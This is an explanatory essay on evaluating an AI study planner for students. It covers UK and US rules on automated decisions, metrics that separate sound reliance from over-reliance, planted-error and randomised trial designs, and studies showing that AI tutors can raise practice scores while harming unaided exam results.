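The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has advised that a human reviewer must have real influence over the result and the authority and competence to override the system. A student who taps "accept" without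 reading would probably fail that test. But the advice concerns reviewers inside an organisation, so it doesn't settle whether a student's own choice counts as human involvement.

The policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education*, from England's Department for Education, makes both the person who produces a document with AI and their organisation responsible for its quality, so it is harder to leave a teacher with all the blame. Under the department's product safety guidance, AI tools for schools should also alert a supervisor when a pupil tries to reach harmful content or may be disclosing a safeguarding problem. Those are good reasons to override a pupil's privacy, but they wouldn't justify reporting every hasty decision in an algebra exercise to a teacher.

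The US Department of Education told recipients of federal grants in a July 2025 letter that they may spend the money on AI for tutoring and for college and career advice if they follow existing law. According to the letter, AI should support educators, not replace them. The letter doesn't create a right to refuse an AI's proposal.

An older American privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, may matter more for the planner's records. It lets parents inspect the education records that a school, or a company acting for it, keeps about their child. The right passes to the student when they turn 18 or enter college. If a school provides the planner, the parents of a 17-year-old might therefore be able to read the log of what their child accepted and how long each answer took. Developers should tell students this before the planner makes its first proposal.

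## Testing whether learners still decide and still learn

Two things need testing: whether students catch the planner's mistakes, and whether they can do algebra and plan a week once the planner is gone. A developer can find out in four stages, starting with the cheapest:

| Stage | What happens | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated learners | Programs act as students who accept everything, refuse everything or change over time | Faults that appear with a predictable kind of student | How real students behave |
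| Small trial with planted errors | Students judge proposals, some of them deliberately faulty | The belief that students catch most mistakes | Whether the planner improves anyone's results |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which version each student uses for six weeks | The explanation that keener students picked the better version | Whether the gains last without the planner |
| Follow-up without AI | Everyone takes unaided tests weeks later | The explanation that the AI was doing the work | Which feature of the planner made the difference |

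### Starting with simulated students

In the first stage, the developer writes programs that behave like different students and runs each through six weeks of proposals, much as Noh and colleagues did for task selection. One program might accept every proposal. If that leaves it with no essay practice, the planner has a fault that the developer can fix before real students use it.

Simulated students should also change over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) models three kinds of change. Some people agree with the advice more and more (automation bias), some agree less each time it proves wrong (alert fatigue), and some get better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a simulated student accepts 20% of faulty proposals in the first week, and the rate rises by 10 percentage points each week. It reaches 70%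 in the sixth week and averages 45% over the six weeks, so a one-week trial would miss most of the problem.

Those 10 points are made up, and a simulation can't supply the real figure. The alert-fatigue model also assumes that people soon find out if the advice was wrong. The student may not find out until the exam, so it would be more realistic to simulate someone who tires of the number of proposals.

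### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose two learners each judge the same 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain planted errors:

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Faulty proposals accepted | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All proposals accepted | 91 | 68 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 80 |

By acceptance rate, A's planner looks like the greater success. By correct decisions, the two learners are about equal. But someone who accepted all 100 proposals without reading them would make 80 correct decisions, so A has done only slightly better than that. Two separate rates show the difference:

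- Sound-acceptance rate = sound proposals accepted ÷ all sound proposals. A scores 95% and B 80%.
- Error-catching rate = faulty proposals refused ÷ all faulty proposals. A scores 25% and B 80%.

B also turned down 16 sound proposals, so B is not better in every setting. If only 5% of proposals were faulty and each learner accepted sound and faulty proposals at the same rates as before, A would decide correctly about 92% of the time and B 80%. If half were faulty, A would fall to 60% and B would stay at 80%. With the original mix, B does better overall if accepting a faulty proposal does at least about 10% more harm than refusing a sound one.

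*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that fits B better than A: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) borrows a way to measure this from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The "hit rate" is the share of correct advice that someone follows, and the "false-alarm rate" is the share of incorrect advice that they follow, which is 100% minus the error-catching rate. The standard measure of discrimination is:

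d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A scores 1.645 − 0.674, or about 0.97, and B scores 0.842 − (−0.842), or about 1.68. A second measure, response bias, is the general readiness to accept advice regardless of its quality. B has no response bias, while A is strongly biased towards accepting.

### What the learner would have done alone

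A may accept some of the planner's proposals without relying on it, because A would have made the same changes anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore uses measures that count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people change to match the advice when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for cases where people replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

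Suppose A drafts a timetable before seeing each proposal, and the drafts already match 50 of the sound proposals and four of the faulty ones. A accepts all 54 matching proposals. A then accepts 26 of the remaining 30 sound proposals, which gives a relative AI reliance of 87%, and refuses five of the remaining 16 faulty ones, which gives a relative self-reliance of 31%. The 95% and 25% in the simpler calculation partly measured how well A plans alone.

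A drawback of these measures is that asking people for a first answer changes what they do next. Buçinca and colleagues used it to reduce over-reliance. A developer should collect first answers in a separate session, or the test will make the everyday planner look safer than it is.

Partial acceptance needs another measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which is how much of the way someone moves towards the advice. If a student planned to move no hours, the planner suggests moving two, and the student moves one, the weight is 0.5. Like the acceptance rate, this doesn't show whether the change was wise.

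### When a better score means more agreement

The confusion between A and B occurs in real experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice three times in four. People using one interface followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% for people using another. The second interface led to more correct decisions, about 67% compared with 62%, but only because people agreed with the AI more often. Always following the AI would have led to 75% correct decisions. Richer interfaces did not help people tell good advice from bad.

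Refusal rates can also mislead. Participants in that experiment overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those. When a developer cites frequent refusals as evidence that students are making their own decisions, the students may be ignoring good proposals.

In *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, Chen (2026) asked 95 people to judge whether tutors' praise for students was appropriate. With AI advice, people who had never tutored did better than experienced tutors, because they followed the AI more closely and it was right 88% of the time. When the AI gave written reasons, people rejected less of its correct advice but accepted more of its incorrect advice, which a single accuracy score would not have shown.

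In *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, a study of students commenting on one another's work, only 9% of the AI's suggestions led to a revision. Suggestions that described the student's comment less accurately were more likely to lead to one, perhaps because students saw something to correct. Counting every revision as a success for the AI would therefore count some of its inaccurate suggestions as successes.

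### Planting errors without harming anyone

In normal use, nobody can say for certain which proposals were sound, so the developer can plant some with known errors. A faulty proposal might ignore a coursework deadline, or treat a run of careless slips as ignorance of algebra. The student must be able to spot each error from the screen or from what they know, since otherwise catching it would be luck. Two teachers should judge the proposals independently, and the developer should drop any they disagree on.

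The faulty proposals should also look like the others. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that made a chatbot's replies wrong but kept their style and fluency. The pupils were designing the chatbots, and the tool changed replies only when a pupil's instructions were unclear or poorly specified. This makes sense for teaching pupils to write instructions, but it would spoil a measurement because the weakest pupils would see the most errors. A trial of the planner should therefore assign errors to learners at random.

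Planted errors can harm learners' performance. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied learners using a science and technology chatbot that sometimes gave them false information. According to Stevens News, a university news service, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they could check the information and were offered a reward for reporting errors. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't.

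When an exam is six weeks away, the safest test is to have students review proposals for fictional students, whose results, deadlines and goals are shown on the screen. The developer can tell the reviewers in advance that some proposals contain deliberate mistakes. This will probably make them more alert than usual, so the share of errors they catch will be closer to a best case. If they still catch only a quarter of the errors, the school can stop treating student review as a safeguard.

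A separate session can also provide enough proposals for the test. At one proposal a week, the planner would need almost two years to show a student 100. Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish A from B, but with only five, the difference between catching one and catching four could easily be due to chance. A small trial can therefore estimate the rate for a group of students more reliably than for any one of them.

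In fictional cases, students can't draw on private knowledge, such as a headache during the test, and they have less reason to care. The developer could add one or two faulty proposals about the student's own timetable, as long as the planner reveals the mistake right after the student answers and never applies the change.

### Varying only the right to refuse

A randomised comparison with students who have no planner can show whether the planner helps, but not whether letting learners decide contributes to the benefit. Testing that requires two groups that get the same evidence and the same proposals at the same time, with only one group able to refuse. In the other group, the two hours move to algebra whatever the student thinks. A third group without the planner would show whether either version helps.

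None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison, though one may exist elsewhere. Dai and colleagues varied who chose the type of physics help. Xie and colleagues let the system pick exercises for one group, but also took away that group's map of the course. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess programme that varied who could start an exchange, comparing tips timed by the system with a version in which students could also ask for help. The evaluations of LearnMate² and Agentic University changed many features at once. Son's experiment on spacing used the closest method, overruling some people's choices at random, but no system had proposed anything to them.

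The gap may exist partly because the comparison needs many students. Suppose one student in five refuses a proposal, and refusing raises that student's exam result by 5 marks. The average difference between the groups is then only 1 mark. If results have a standard deviation of 15 marks, a trial would need about 3,500 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A smaller trial would ask every student to accept or refuse a proposed change, then randomly choose which refusals to honor. The researchers would compare only the students who refused, half of whom would get the change anyway. Under the same assumptions, this trial would need about 1,400 students in total instead of 7,000. Students would have to agree to this beforehand, and the trial should include only changes they can soon reverse.

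The smaller design tests whether students refuse the right proposals. It can't measure any benefit from students knowing that their answer counts, such as reading the evidence more carefully, because everyone in it knows that the system may overrule them. The larger trial would capture both. Only its first proposal is strictly the same for everyone, because after the first refusal the groups will have different timetables, which produce different results and therefore different proposals. Even if refusing made no difference to marks, students would still have reasons to want the final say over their own time.

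### Why good practice scores are not learning

In the last stage, learners work without the AI. The best-known reason for this stage is a trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

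Chance decided what help each class had during practice. Some classes had only books and notes. Others had a plain chat tutor running on GPT-4, or a guarded version that gave hints and withheld full solutions. Teachers had supplied the guarded tutor with the right answers and common mistakes. The table shows average scores as a share of full marks, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades:

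| Help during practice | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain tutor | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Guarded tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The plain tutor raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Practice scores alone would have made both tutors look successful. The pupils' impressions were also unreliable, since those with the plain tutor did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

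The plain tutor ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model, and Bastani and colleagues found that it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. But its reasoning errors during practice had no detectable effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problems, which suggests that they were copying answers without following them. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but copying would be just as easy. The trial can't show how much the hints contributed, because the guarded tutor also had the correct solutions. The exam came straight after practice, so it doesn't measure what pupils remembered later.

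*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students keep checking the quality of their own work, which is closer to planning. In ten university courses, 1,625 students reviewed study material written by classmates. For four weeks, an AI prompted them to improve reviews that were too general or lacked detail. The experiment took place in 2020, before chatbots were common, and the AI used fixed rules and comparisons of wording. For the next four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned students to keep the prompts, lose them, get a checklist instead, or have both the prompts and the checklist.

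Students who lost the prompts wrote shorter, less relevant reviews that repeated more of their earlier comments, according to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*. They had evidently not formed a habit after four weeks of reminders. Checklists were less effective than the prompts, and adding them to the prompts made no significant difference. Every student had started with the prompts, so the experiment can't show whether those who lost them ended up worse than students who never had them.

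### What newer trials found

Trials with later models disagree about whether AI help harms learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let people practise fractions with GPT-5 and then removed it without warning. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, while those who had practised alone solved 74%. The GPT-5 group also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%).

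Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded people. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could have it solve those problems for them. The analysis kept 185 of the 191 people with AI and only 120 of the 163 without, so the group without AI had probably lost more of its weakest members. When Liu and colleagues repeated the trial with an ability test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A trial of the planner should also test students before they get it and never exclude anyone because of results they achieved with help.

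In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 American undergraduates, by contrast, access to AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.28 standard deviations the same day and 0.21 a week later, although the second result just missed significance (p = 0.068). Students with AI also admitted more often to breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the same-day gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. This is a good reason to supervise unaided tests and to include a delayed one that students don't expect.

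The two trials probably had different results because people used the AI differently. In the repeat of the fractions trial, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, while Contractor and Reyes's students most often asked for explanations. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI to help them think. Later test scores rose in four of them.

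In a mathematics course with 148 students, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) found that an AI tutor improved homework but not exam results. Chen appears to describe the same course, and adds that students who used its chatbot more did worse in the exam, but that there was no such link for a tool that commented on students' own proofs. This may be because struggling students turned to the chatbot more. The LearnLM Team (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, compared human tutors with a Google model trained for teaching. Among 165 British pupils, those with the model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The comparison doesn't show how pupils would have done without a tutor.

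The follow-up for the planner needs one test of algebra and essays and another of planning. In the planning test, students could draw up a month's timetable without help, using a fictional classmate's results and deadlines. Teachers would mark it without knowing which students had the planner. Students should take both tests soon after the exam and again in their first term at university.

### Effects that build up over weeks

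A student's tenth proposal may affect them differently from their first. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend measuring four effects, which requires some people to start using the system late and others to stop early. A small version for the planner might have four groups. The last column gives made-up results for the share of sound planning decisions in week four:

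| Group | Weeks 1 to 3 | Week 4 | Sound decisions in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No planner | No planner | 60% |
| Late start | No planner | Planner | 72% |
| Always | Planner | Planner | 66% |
| Early stop | Planner | No planner | 55% |

The immediate effect, which compares a late start with never having the planner, is +12 points. The habituation effect, which compares always having the planner with a late start, is −6 points. Their sum is the global effect of +6, the only one of the three that an ordinary two-group trial would measure. The developer would learn from such a trial that the planner helps, but not that half of the benefit wears off in three weeks.

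The skilling effect is the difference between stopping the planner early and never having it. Here it is −5 points, so three weeks with the planner left students worse at planning alone than if they had never used it. Darvishi and colleagues could not measure this effect because they had no "never" group.

A simpler design gives every student the planner in some weeks and not in others, at random. But what students learn, or stop doing, in one week carries over into the next, so the weeks without the planner no longer show what students would do if they had never had it. Wang and Baiocchi's full design avoids this problem by staggering the starts and stops across the whole trial, but it needs more people. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the full design estimated the global effect more accurately than the simpler one once a trial had about 175 people if the carry-over was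 strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak.

The design also assumes that the system stays the same and gives one clear recommendation at a time, so the developer should freeze the planner's software and its threshold for making a proposal until the trial ends. Even then, a planner that remembers a student's refusals and adjusts to them would change from week to week. Wang and Baiocchi leave to future work the problem of measuring people and systems that adapt to each other.
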